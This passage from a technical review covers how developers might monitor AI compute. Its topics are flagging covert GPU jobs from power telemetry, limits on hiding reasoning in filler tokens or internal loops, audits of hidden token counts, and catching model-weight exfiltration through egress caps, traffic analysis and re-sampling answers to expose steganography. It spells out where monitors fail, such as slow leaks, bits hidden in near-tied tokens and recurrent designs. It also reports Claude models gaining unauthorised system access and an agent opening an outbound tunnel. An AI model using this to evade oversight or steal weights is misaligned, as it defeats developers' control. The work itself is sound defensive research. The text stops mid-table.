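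These rates are low partly because the library filters out most of the flags. A monitor looking for covert work has no such library and would have to investigate the unmatched windows too. Chen and colleagues typically set each test to flag the most unusual 1% of windows. With a new window every second, each test would raise 864 flags a day on a machine with nothing wrong. Comparing a job with itself also cannot reveal anything that was there from the start. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for faults, and it would apply equally to covert work.

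Some detectors need information from inside the customer's software. *eACGM* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) fits a statistical distribution to hardware and software readings together. Chen and colleagues found that it missed all four of their test faults when it ran on the host machine, where it had no access to the customer's software.

The study by Kadel and colleagues is the best guide to how an isolation forest performs on a working cluster. They used 79 days of data from 118 servers, eight of them with GPUs, and tested on the last 12 days. Only 44% of the isolation forest's alerts were correct, and it found 56% of the faults. Their full system also used scheduler records, comparisons between servers, and physical checks, such as whether power draw fits the workload. With these additions, 91% of alerts were correct and the system found 82% of the faults.

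Two cases show how the scheduler records helped. When one GPU server's power draw jumped from 690 to about 915 watts, the statistical tests detected the change, but the system suppressed the alert because a job had just started. When the researchers injected an extra 130 watts on a server with no scheduled job, the system raised an alert that lasted the full four hours. A covert job on an idle server would probably look much like this injected load.

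The reported rates imply roughly 14 false alerts in 12 days, or about 100 a day for a cluster of 10,000 such servers, which staff could probably handle. But the last stage of the system learned from labelled faults, so the result does not show what a detector could achieve without labelled examples. Kadel and colleagues also injected 140 of the 169 test faults. With only naturally occurring faults, a smaller share of the alerts would have been correct.

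By comparison, Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day across 10,000 GPUs.

### When the permitted work changes every week

All of Kimpson's permitted AI work came from one small model. A busy cluster runs many models and changes them often, and each new type of work needs its own recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the detector flagged every window of prefill.

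Recordings can also go out of date when the work stays the same. Kimpson fitted some trial detectors to about four minutes of text generation from a single run. They flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of text generation from other days. The main detector, whose reference covered several days, flagged 5 of 850 windows of text generation, each the first window of a run. It was less consistent on idle windows, flagging 0.1% of them one day and 9% the next.

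Maintenance and software updates can cause larger changes. Kadel and colleagues show that a server's normal air temperature shifted after maintenance. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports that a software update to a parking service made its processor use much more erratic. About ten minutes later, the monitoring system raised an alarm that the normal pattern had changed and recommended retraining.

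One response is to let the detector adapt by itself. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, 2025) describes a system that adds new normal patterns and deactivates old ones. This makes sense for detecting faults, but an adaptive detector might eventually classify a covert job as normal. A person should therefore check that a known change explains each update to the reference before approving it.

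Hidden work is also harder to detect when the list of permitted work is longer. On a research cluster, the list would include training, so a single reference for the whole cluster could not flag covert training. A developer could instead keep a separate reference for each type of job and use the scheduler to choose the right one for each GPU. The detector would then check whether each GPU is doing the job listed for it. Kimpson did not test the method with a longer list.

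The recordings take little computing time. If a cluster introduces 20 types of work a week and each needs six 14-minute sessions, the total is 28 GPU-hours a week. A developer could automate the recordings, but an inspector would have to confirm what the GPU was running for all 28 hours, every week. The method therefore seems best suited to data centres that serve a few models for months at a time, and to GPUs that the operator has declared idle. A developer could also use it in these places to look for jobs started by its own agents, although none of these experiments involved an AI agent hiding work.

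### A procedure for setting up the detector

1. Record every permitted workload on the machines to be monitored, over several days and at the usual range of loads. An inspector has to confirm what is running. A developer should make the recordings on machines that no agent can reach. Use the same measuring equipment throughout, because electrical noise may have dominated Kimpson's idle readings and different equipment could shift the threshold.
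2. Divide the recordings by session into three sets, one for fitting the detector, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. Every permitted workload has to appear in all three.
3. Set the threshold, then measure false alarms on the test set separately for each workload. To show with 95% confidence that a workload causes less than one false alarm per GPU per day, the detector has to get through about three GPU-days of it without any, assuming that false alarms are independent.
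4. Run known training as a control. Include full fine-tuning, LoRA and small amounts of training mixed with permitted work, and repeat the controls without warning during normal operation. If the detector misses one that it should be able to catch, investigate the reference recordings before relying on it again.
5. Re-record after any change to the models, serving software, drivers, hardware or cooling, and then repeat the controls. Keep the old recordings, so that a reviewer can check whether a series of small updates has gradually widened what the detector accepts.

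## What resource use can show about hidden reasoning

An AI model can reason about something its developer never asked it to while it does an approved job. Checking whether a GPU is running its declared work does not detect this, because the declared work is running. Telemetry can reveal hidden reasoning only if the reasoning takes extra computation, which depends on where it happens.

| Where the hidden reasoning happens | Extra computation | What a monitor could measure |
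|---|---|---|
| In tokens that the model would write anyway | None | Almost nothing |
| In extra tokens that carry no meaning or never reach the reader | About 2N operations per token | Token count, response time and energy |
| In internal loops between tokens | Grows with the number of loops | Time and energy per visible token |

The monitor is usually the developer, and the model may be hiding something. But the research on counting hidden tokens comes from cases where customers suspect a provider of overcharging them.

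### Why each token costs about the same

An ordinary transformer passes every token once through a fixed stack of layers. It performs the same sequence of multiplications, on different numbers, whether it is completing a nursery rhyme or planning a deception. By the 2N rule, which estimates two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token in either case. Reasoning inside a forward pass therefore adds no computation to measure.

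The cost does vary a little, for four reasons:

- Context length. Attention takes longer when there are more earlier tokens. In a model with a width of 8,192, another 200 tokens of context add about 0.2% to the cost of each later token, whatever those 200 tokens mean.
- Expert routing. A mixture-of-experts model usually picks the same number of weight groups for each token, so the arithmetic stays constant, but the choice can affect traffic between GPUs and waiting times.
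- Speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so predictable text takes fewer passes. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes earlier attacks that used the resulting differences in timing to learn about private conversations.
- Data-dependent power. The energy per operation depends partly on the numbers being multiplied.

The last of these comes closest to revealing what a model is computing. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used the electromagnetic emissions of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The aim was to infer the model's output tokens and its final internal state, and from that state the user's prompt. The attack would probably be much harder on a data-centre GPU, which works on many users' requests at once. It would also be of little use to a developer, who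 can read the model's internal state directly from memory.

No preprint posted since June 2025 directly tests whether telemetry can reveal hidden reasoning, though some use telemetry for privacy attacks. Such a test may exist elsewhere, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to detect hidden reasoning from expert routing.

### How much reasoning fits into one pass

A single forward pass can perform many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points where a person could read the model's reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, those points are the tokens.

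The number of sequential steps a network needs can be calculated by breaking it into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, because pairs can be added at the same time. A layer with four inputs therefore needs four steps: one to multiply the inputs by the weights, two to add the results and one for the activation function.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds at full context length run from 4,490 steps for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The formula for the larger model is

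depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the context. Doubling the context adds only 20 steps. Meaningless extra tokens therefore give a model more room for parallel work but hardly any for longer chains of steps. The bound does not show how much of this depth a model uses for reasoning.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved a related limit on filler, meaning text that replaces a model's chain of thought (the steps it writes before answering) and does not depend on the chain's content. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. With filler, a model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however the developer trained the model.

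Researchers tested small transformers on working out the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects. Models trained to write down the running result solved lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased these written results, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the level of guessing. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters fell by 52 to 82 percentage points when their chains of thought were removed.

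This helps a monitor, because a long plan in which each step depends on the last should need either written tokens or internal loops. But the proof applies only to problems that are long compared with the model's depth, and nobody knows the limit for most practical tasks. The written steps also don't have to be readable. A model could write them in a private code, which would add to the token count, or encode them in text it was going to write anyway, which would add no tokens.

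### Experiments with filler tokens

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) measures how much models gain from tokens that carry no information about the problem. It uses three tasks with 1,000 problems each: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating expressions with five to seven operations, and counting the variables in a short piece of code.

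The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. In the main comparison, each prompt began with ten solved examples. The researchers inserted a fixed filler sequence between the question and the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a list of animals. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it could not contain a hint. They tried 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 percentage points.

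The comparison covers 13 models on the first two tasks, because most models already solved nearly all of the variable-counting problems. The table shows some of the results with the numbers from 1 to 100, which take up about 200 tokens.

| Model | Expressions, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
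| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5%, 40.2% | 61.0%, 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6's apparent 30-point gain on the expressions is unreliable because the researchers could not stop it from writing out its reasoning in about 90% of its answers. They discarded those answers, and the problems that remained were probably easier than average.

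In a further experiment, the system prompt told the model to reply "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product met a certain condition. The easiest condition was that the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products for which Opus 4.5 correctly replied "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, and its accuracy on the other multiplications did not fall. Filler did not help significantly with two harder conditions, which were based on remainders after division by 3 and by 7.

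The result shows that a model can do a second calculation without leaving a trace of it in the text. But the calculation was very small. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so the model only had to check two final digits. About a quarter of random products are odd, so the 11-point rise rests on roughly 250 problems. Baherwani and colleagues say they demonstrated a capability and did not test whether filler can evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

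Extra tokens do not always mean extra reasoning either. In a test on the open model Qwen3-235B without solved examples, adding filler tokens raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on anything earlier in the prompt. The model could not have used those tokens to work on the question, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. A meter would record the same extra computation in both runs. It would also record extra computation for GLM-5, which showed no significant gain from filler.

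Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to hide its work on a second question inside its written reasoning about a first. This would be the worst case for telemetry, because the visible text would serve both questions without extra computation. The model instead learned ways to earn the reward without hiding anything. Its accuracy on the second question held up when the researchers removed the reasoning about the first or replaced it with a single random token. This negative result is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one model and a few training rewards.

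Looking inside the model may work better than measuring its resource use. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer to the variable-counting problems from the model's internal state while it processed the filler. With a list of animals as filler, the classifiers were right up to 70% of the time, compared with 57% at best without filler and 20% by chance. This method requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has but an outside inspector measuring power does not.

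### What 100 extra tokens cost

If a model with 70 billion parameters processes 100 extra tokens at 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations each, it performs 1.4 × 10¹³ extra operations. At 1 picojoule per operation, they would use 14 joules, which a 400-watt card uses in 35 milliseconds. At the 2.5 picojoules per operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured for a language-model layer, they would use 35 joules. A 35-millisecond burst could fall entirely between two of an A100's power samples.

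This estimate applies to filler that is already in the prompt. If the model generates the filler itself, the GPUs have to read all 140 gigabytes of weights for each token. Two A100s could each hold 70 gigabytes of the weights and read them in about 35 milliseconds at 2 terabytes per second, so the 100 tokens would take about 3.5 seconds. If each card drew 300 watts, the two would use about 2,100 joules, 150 times the estimate from arithmetic alone.

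That would be easy to measure on a machine with a single user, but on a commercial server each reading of the weights serves many users. With 64 users, the energy attributable to the extra tokens falls to about 33 joules. The total power draw hardly changes, because another user's answer would otherwise have taken their place in the batch. At this speed, the two cards generate about 6.6 million tokens an hour, and the 100 hidden tokens are 0.0015% of them.

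Hidden reasoning would be easier to find if it occurred in every answer. If each 500-token answer came with 100 hidden tokens, the server would generate 20% more tokens than it delivered. A developer could detect this by counting the model's forward passes and comparing them with the tokens in the transcript. Power readings alone would be a poor substitute because energy per token depends heavily on batch size.

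The count of forward passes would have to come from software that the model cannot alter. It is most useful when someone or something has removed tokens from the record, because if the filler is still in the transcript, a reader can see a string of meaningless numbers without any telemetry.

### Estimating length from time

Response time is the easiest sign of hidden tokens to observe from outside. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) recorded how long OpenAI's models took to return their first visible token. For GPT-5, the median delay in one test was 0.9 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.3 seconds at the highest. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) found that generation time for long reasoning outputs rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the delay is a reasonable guide to the number of hidden tokens on a lightly used machine.

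Response time is a much worse guide to hidden reasoning on a busy server than on a lightly loaded one. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a heavier load on the server added 48 seconds to the response time of an answer with reasoning. A customer timing the response could easily mistake that delay for time spent generating thousands of hidden tokens. The server recorded separately how long each request waited, how long it took to produce a first token and how long it spent generating. A developer with such records can subtract the waiting time, but must also allow for slower generation when more users share the machine.

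Another program on the same server can also estimate the length of a model's output. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) ran a language model on one GPU, with part of the model in the server's main memory, and a timing program without special privileges on another. For answers of 7 to 256 tokens, the lengths estimated from the program's timings had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.80 with the true lengths, where 1 is a perfect ordering from shortest to longest.

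The method worked on six of nine fresh runs across the three larger models. On most models, it sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a coarse measure of how busy the GPU was. A developer may therefore learn about as much from the ordinary utilisation readings it already collects. With an error of this size, a monitor could tell a long answer from a short one but would probably miss a few dozen extra tokens.

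### Models that loop internally

Looped models, which repeat some of their layers, can do more computation between visible tokens. Models with a continuous latent chain of thought can too. They feed their final internal state back in as the next input without first turning it into a token.

Latent reasoning steps and looped layers both leave a physical trace. Each latent step takes a full forward pass, so running 100 of them in a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, the same as generating 100 tokens. In a looped model of that size, if the repeated layers hold half the weights, each loop takes 7 × 10¹⁰ operations and the remaining layers take another 7 × 10¹⁰ once per token. A token therefore needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations with four loops and 1.19 × 10¹² with 16, or 3.4 times as many.

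If the number of loops is fixed, every token again uses the same resources, so a monitor can't learn anything about a particular answer from the total. If the model can choose how long to loop, tokens that take unusually long or use unusually large amounts of energy show where it did more work. A developer could log the number of loops, which would be more precise than inferring it from power. But a model designed this way is supposed to loop longer on hard problems, so a monitor would first have to learn what is normal for each kind of question. Batching would also make the power reading less precise, as it does for extra tokens.

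The extra computation matters because it allows more steps that each depend on the one before. If nobody can interpret the intermediate states, 100 latent steps could raise the opaque serial depth of a model like Gemma 3 roughly a hundredfold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat these states as unreadable for this purpose, but note that it may be possible to translate them into words.

Compute is not always a good measure of how much a model can hide, however. Recurrent layers carry an internal state forward from each token to the next. They do the same amount of work for every token, yet the chain of unreadable steps grows with the length of the text. For L layers, T tokens and a width of D, the bounds compare as follows:

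- Ordinary transformer: proportional to L × (log T + log D)
- Network with recurrent layers: proportional to (L + T) × log D

When the text is long, T is far larger than L, so the recurrent network can carry out much longer chains of hidden reasoning with constant compute per token. Telemetry would not show this difference, so a developer would have to know the model's design to detect it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason.

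### Auditing the number of hidden tokens

Commercial services often withhold a model's reasoning but charge for it by the token. Several research groups have built audits to check those charges, and these audits provide the best available evidence of how accurately outsiders can count tokens they cannot read.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that needs the provider's cooperation. The provider computes a numerical summary of every reasoning token and of the block of text around it, then combines hashes of these summaries into a single value that commits the provider to the full list. An auditor requests a random sample of the summaries and checks them against that value. Two small classifiers then test whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

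The audit detected 94.7% of cases when forged tokens outnumbered real ones by three to one, but only 40.1% when the provider forged 10% of the tokens. In individual checks, the token classifier wrongly rejected 17% of honest samples and the block classifier wrongly rejected 12%. The full audit should wrongly flag fewer honest providers, because it examines more blocks before giving a result.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PALACE, a system that predicts the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. It still needs samples of the provider's reasoning for training. The results below are for a version built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

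| Type of question | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total for all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Coding | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medical | 60% | 34% | 17% |

An auditor who flagged every answer whose reported count differed from the prediction by more than about a third would wrongly flag over a third of honest mathematics answers. Totals over many answers are more accurate because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. PALACE is therefore better suited to checking a month's bill than to finding a single answer with extra reasoning.

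Both groups tested their systems on stored reasoning from DeepSeek models, not on live services. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 15 live services and flagged seven for behaviour consistent with deliberately lengthened answers, but they examined only visible tokens.

These audits are also designed to catch a dishonest provider reporting more tokens than the model generated, whereas a safety monitor is looking for covert reasoning, which would involve unreported tokens. CoIn checks whether the reported tokens are plausible and cannot find any that the provider left out. PALACE might flag a suspiciously high count if the count included the hidden tokens, but it would not detect them otherwise. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing either audit does not even prove that the reported count is right, because the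 evidence comes from the provider.

More recent proposals tie the count to the computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026) uses verifiable computation to check a small random sample of requests, which reduces the server's throughput by less than 1%. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) describes a system that links each charge, including the charge for hidden reasoning, to a particular run of a registered model. The evidence is either a signed record from protected hardware or a cryptographic proof, which the provider can postpone until someone requests an audit. With signed records, the system kept 94–107% of normal throughput across five models.

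A developer could adapt this approach to check that its own servers record every token a model generates. An inspector could use it too, if the operator accepted the protected hardware or the proofs. Either way, the protected count would have to cover every forward pass on the machine, since a run outside the system would have no receipt to check.

An exact token count does not show what the tokens were about. A valid receipt for 3,000 reasoning tokens would look the same if 500 of them concerned something other than the user's question, and someone would have to read those 500 to find out what they were for. CoIn's relevance test gives a little information about content, but it makes errors on genuine blocks, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to the dead ends and digressions that honest reasoning often contains.

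## Using network traffic to detect exfiltration

Stealing a model's weights barely changes a machine's power draw, so a monitor has to look for the theft mainly in network traffic. The monitor is normally the developer, which owns the network equipment. In the research, the thief is an outside hacker, a dishonest employee or someone who controls a compromised server. The experiments did not use AI agents, but an agent that took over a server would have much the same options.

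### What traffic shows without its content

Encryption hides what a connection carries, but a monitor can still measure several things about it.

| Measurement | What could point to theft | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | An address that the machine has never contacted before | A new customer or supplier |
| Volume | More data going out than the work requires | A backup, or a busy day |
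| Timing | Transfers at fixed intervals or at odd hours | Scheduled jobs |
| Connection length | A connection that stays open for days | A long-running task |
| Protocol | File transfer or remote login from a server that only answers users | Maintenance |

These signs are most useful on machines with a narrow job. A training cluster that exchanges data only with its own storage does not need to contact the internet, so the developer can block every destination outside a short list and investigate each attempt to reach one. That rule would cover an outbound tunnel like the one the agent in *Let It Flow* opened, whatever the tunnel carried. An inference server is harder to monitor because it constantly exchanges encrypted data with outside users.

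*Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (2020), a review of the field, explains that traffic carrying stolen data resembles normal traffic and that encryption hides most of the content that could distinguish the two. Firewalls and similar tools recognise known attacks accurately but miss new ones. According to the review, employees are even harder to catch than outsiders.

### How slowly a thief would have to work

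The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the rate at which they leave the network. Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte and the service normally sends 4 megabytes of text a second, or about 350 gigabytes a day.

| Rate of the theft | Compared with normal traffic | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s (a full 1 Gbit/s link) | 31 times as much | 2.2 hours |
| 4 MB/s | The same amount | 2.9 days |
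| 400 kB/s | 10% | 29 days |
| 116 kB/s | 3% | 100 days |
| 40 kB/s | 1% | 289 days |

A simple volume alarm would catch the first two, but an extra 3% would be hidden by the ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends. Averaging over several weeks smooths out those differences, but volume alone still cannot distinguish theft from growth, because a popular service could easily grow by more than 3% in 100 days.

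The developer learns more by comparing the bytes sent with the text the model generated. If the developer can predict the bytes from the text to within 1%, an extra 3% is noticeable however fast the service grows. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a related rule that the inference server may send messages only in answer to incoming requests, so a thief would have to hide the weights inside the answers.

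The developer also has to add up traffic across all its machines. Rinberg and colleagues describe a case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. If the weights total 1 terabyte, each server would send only 100 megabytes. Spread over a day, that is about 1.2 kB/s, which an alarm on any single server would probably miss.

The thief may not need the full terabyte either. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size and every transfer time in the table to a quarter, with some loss of quality. A developer should therefore base its calculations on the smallest copy that would still be useful.

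Traffic limits do not protect small secrets such as passwords. At 116 kB/s, a 32-byte encryption key would leave in less than a third of a millisecond. Such a key can be worth as much as the weights. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief could copy an encrypted backup of the weights from a backup service and would then need only the key from the main servers. The backup system therefore needs its own traffic limits, and the developer has to protect keys and passwords by controlling who can read them and replacing them often.

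### Limits on outgoing traffic

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a protected network. This sets a minimum time for stealing a given amount of data over that network, even if nobody detects the theft. If the service in the example had a cap of 5 MB/s, normal traffic would leave 1 MB/s to spare, and stealing 1 terabyte would take 11.6 days. To go faster, a thief would have to displace users' answers, which users would notice. A training cluster has few reasons to send anything out, so its cap can be far lower. At 10 kB/s, stealing the same terabyte would take more than three years.

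The limit only gives the developer time to find the intruder by other means. It also has to run on equipment that the intruder cannot reconfigure.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on egress bandwidth from the computing environments that hold model weights. The company introduced them with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of more than 100 new security controls. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic explains that the limits use the large size of the weights to the defender's advantage, and that security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. To set the limits, staff also had to work out how data leaves the company's systems.

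The report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic expected the limit to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised many of its other systems. It did not design these protections to withstand nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

The report also raises the possibility of moving weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety roadmap. On 19 October 2026, it reported that it had built prototype environments under extreme security rules, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff down. It now plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments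 "in the near future". Such a system must still send some data out to return answers to users.

A network boundary works only if it is configured correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. A developer can check for such mistakes by regularly trying to send harmless data out of each protected network.

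Bandwidth limits could also help an outside inspector keep chips from being used in training runs spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of chips, for example 128, exchange data quickly among themselves while limiting the group's outside connection to a rate high enough for text but too low for training. Over a 4 MB/s connection, exchanging the 16 gigabytes of gradients from the earlier H200 example would take more than an hour, compared with about half a second of computation per step. That is too slow for an ordinary training run, but methods such as DiLoCo exchange data much less often, so an inspector would have to account for them when setting the limit.

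Scher and Thiergart think the approach would need only small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to the operator's code.

### Slow leaks on ordinary networks

Security researchers have tested slow-leak detectors mostly on the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the address behind a website's name. These lookups can generally leave a network, and thieves can hide data in them.

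*Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (2017) tests a detector on traffic that peaked at 47 million DNS lookups an hour. In six days, the detector wrongly flagged 18 domains, an average of three a day, which one analyst could check. False alarms became less frequent as the test went on. By examining several hours of traffic at once, the detector can find leaks as slow as ten credit card numbers in six hours.

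*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) describes a detector that could find leaks as slow as 0.7 bytes per second with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that speed, leaking 1 terabyte of weights would take about 45,000 years, but leaking a 32-byte key would take 46 seconds. Lowering the false-alarm rate raises the minimum speed the detector can find. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, a competing detector missed every leak except those made with one well-known tool.

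These results are good because normal lookups carry very little information, so even a small leak is unusual. An inference server is more like a busy web server, where *Malicious Overtones* (2019) found that data theft is hard to detect. Its detector, which looks for unusual rhythms in communications, worked on a workstation, but the dense, regular traffic on a web server masked even basic leaks. The paper recommends monitoring the internal traffic from the main data stores to such servers.

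An AI developer could look for weight theft by counting the bytes that leave the storage system holding the weights. An inference server normally reads the weights when it starts up and then keeps them in memory. A second full read, or a read by a machine that does not run the model, would be much easier to notice than a 3% rise in outgoing text. But this method would not catch a thief who copies the weights from the memory of a server that has already loaded them.

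*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) shows that exfiltration is much harder to detect when encryption hides both the content and the destination. I2P passes encrypted traffic through volunteers' computers to make it hard to trace. The detector's first stage identifies I2P traffic and wrongly flags 0.006% of normal connections, or an estimated six to eight an hour. The second stage separates theft from ordinary browsing within I2P. It caught 2,339 of 2,519 thefts (93%) but also flagged 12.6% of ordinary browsing sessions.

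The test contained about twice as many thefts as honest sessions. If only one I2P session in 1,000 were a theft, the second stage would raise at least about 125 false alarms for each theft it caught. A developer can avoid this problem by using the first stage alone, because a server that holds model weights has no legitimate reason to use an anonymity network.

### Re-running answers to look for hidden data

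Once a developer has closed the other routes, a thief who controls an inference server can still hide data in the model's answers, a technique called steganography. A language model scores every possible next token, and a separate program called the sampler then picks one at random, favouring high scores. If two words fit a sentence almost equally well, a compromised server could use one to stand for 0 and the other for 1, and the text would still read normally.

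Rinberg and colleagues take advantage of the fact that the sampler's choice is not truly random. In one common method, it picks the token i with the highest value of

lᵢ / T + gᵢ

- lᵢ is the model's score for the token.
- T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is.
- gᵢ is a random-looking number that the sampler calculates from a seed, which is a starting value.

Anyone who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token the sampler should have chosen. The check has four steps:

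1. A gateway between the inference server and the internet logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
3. It processes each prompt and answer together in a single prefill pass, which gives the scores at every position, and compares each token with the one the seed prescribes.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences are too large.

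The check takes less computing time than generating the answer, because prefill handles 3–10 times as many tokens per second as decode. The sample can also be small. If the service in the example sends 2-kilobyte messages, it sends about 173 million a day. If 1% of them carry hidden data, a random sample of 12,460 messages, or 0.007% of the day's total, has a 99% probability of including at least 100 that do.

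Detection is difficult because honest servers don't reproduce their own answers exactly. Computers round every sum, so the order of additions slightly changes the result, and the order on a GPU depends partly on how many requests it is handling at once. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can affect which one the model chooses. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 5% of the points in the outputs, the model continued in more than one way. For a Llama model on their own equipment, the figure was 0.2%.

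### How much information could still get out

The verification server has to accept these honest differences, and a thief can hide data among them. If the server would accept any of k tokens at some position, the thief's choice can carry at most log₂ k bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. Summing these limits over all positions gives an upper limit on the leak, whatever encoding the thief uses.

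Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They classed a token as "safe" if rounding differences could plausibly explain it, "suspicious" if they could not but the token was still among the model's top few candidates, and "dangerous" otherwise. With a cut-off at the top eight candidates, each suspicious token counts as a leak of up to three bits.

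For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the limit was below 0.5% of the information that an unchecked server could send. At that limit, stealing 1 terabyte through a service that sends 1 terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. For the smaller service in the example, the minimum time would rise from 2.9 days to about 19 months.

The false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (1%), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The rate is per token, so at 1% a 500-token answer would contain five false alarms on average, and at 0.01% one such answer in 20 would contain a false alarm. Either rate would overwhelm a security team that investigated every flagged token, so the developer has to combine evidence from many tokens. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to do that.

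The limit also depends on the prompts. An outside accomplice can send the service any prompts and might find some that produce many near ties. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work. They also did not test speculative decoding, which could let more unusual tokens through.

The scheme assumes that the logs are complete, that the thief cannot influence the seeds or predict which answers the verification server will pick, and that this server is secure. It also assumes that no data leaves by another path, such as small delays between messages. Security researchers have shown that a computer's power draw can also carry data out, which a network meter would miss.

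### Combining weak evidence from many answers

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to combine the evidence. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. The method uses the gap in score between the top two tokens at each position, because rounding can easily reverse their order when the gap is small but rarely when it is wide.

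For seven gap sizes, the monitor records whether an answer contains a wrong token at a gap at least that wide. This gives A = 1 if it does and A = 0 if not. Honest answers provide q, a cautious upper estimate of how often this happens without any theft. After each answer, the monitor multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here λ sets how strongly one answer can change the total, and the monitor chooses λ before looking at that answer. With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, an answer with such a token multiplies the total by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If honest answers contain such a token 10% of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1, as in the day-long test for facility power meters.

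The alarm goes off when the average of the seven totals reaches 200. Ville's inequality again keeps the chance that honest traffic triggers it to at most 0.5%. There is also a 0.5% chance that the estimates of q are too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on four models against two kinds of attacker. The first did not know the seed, so the attacker's changes did not necessarily fall on near ties. This attacker hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and the monitor detected it every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers.

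The second thief knew the seed and changed a token only when another was nearly tied with it. The table shows how often the monitor detected him within 250 answers at three leakage rates, with the hidden bits per token in brackets.

| Model | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
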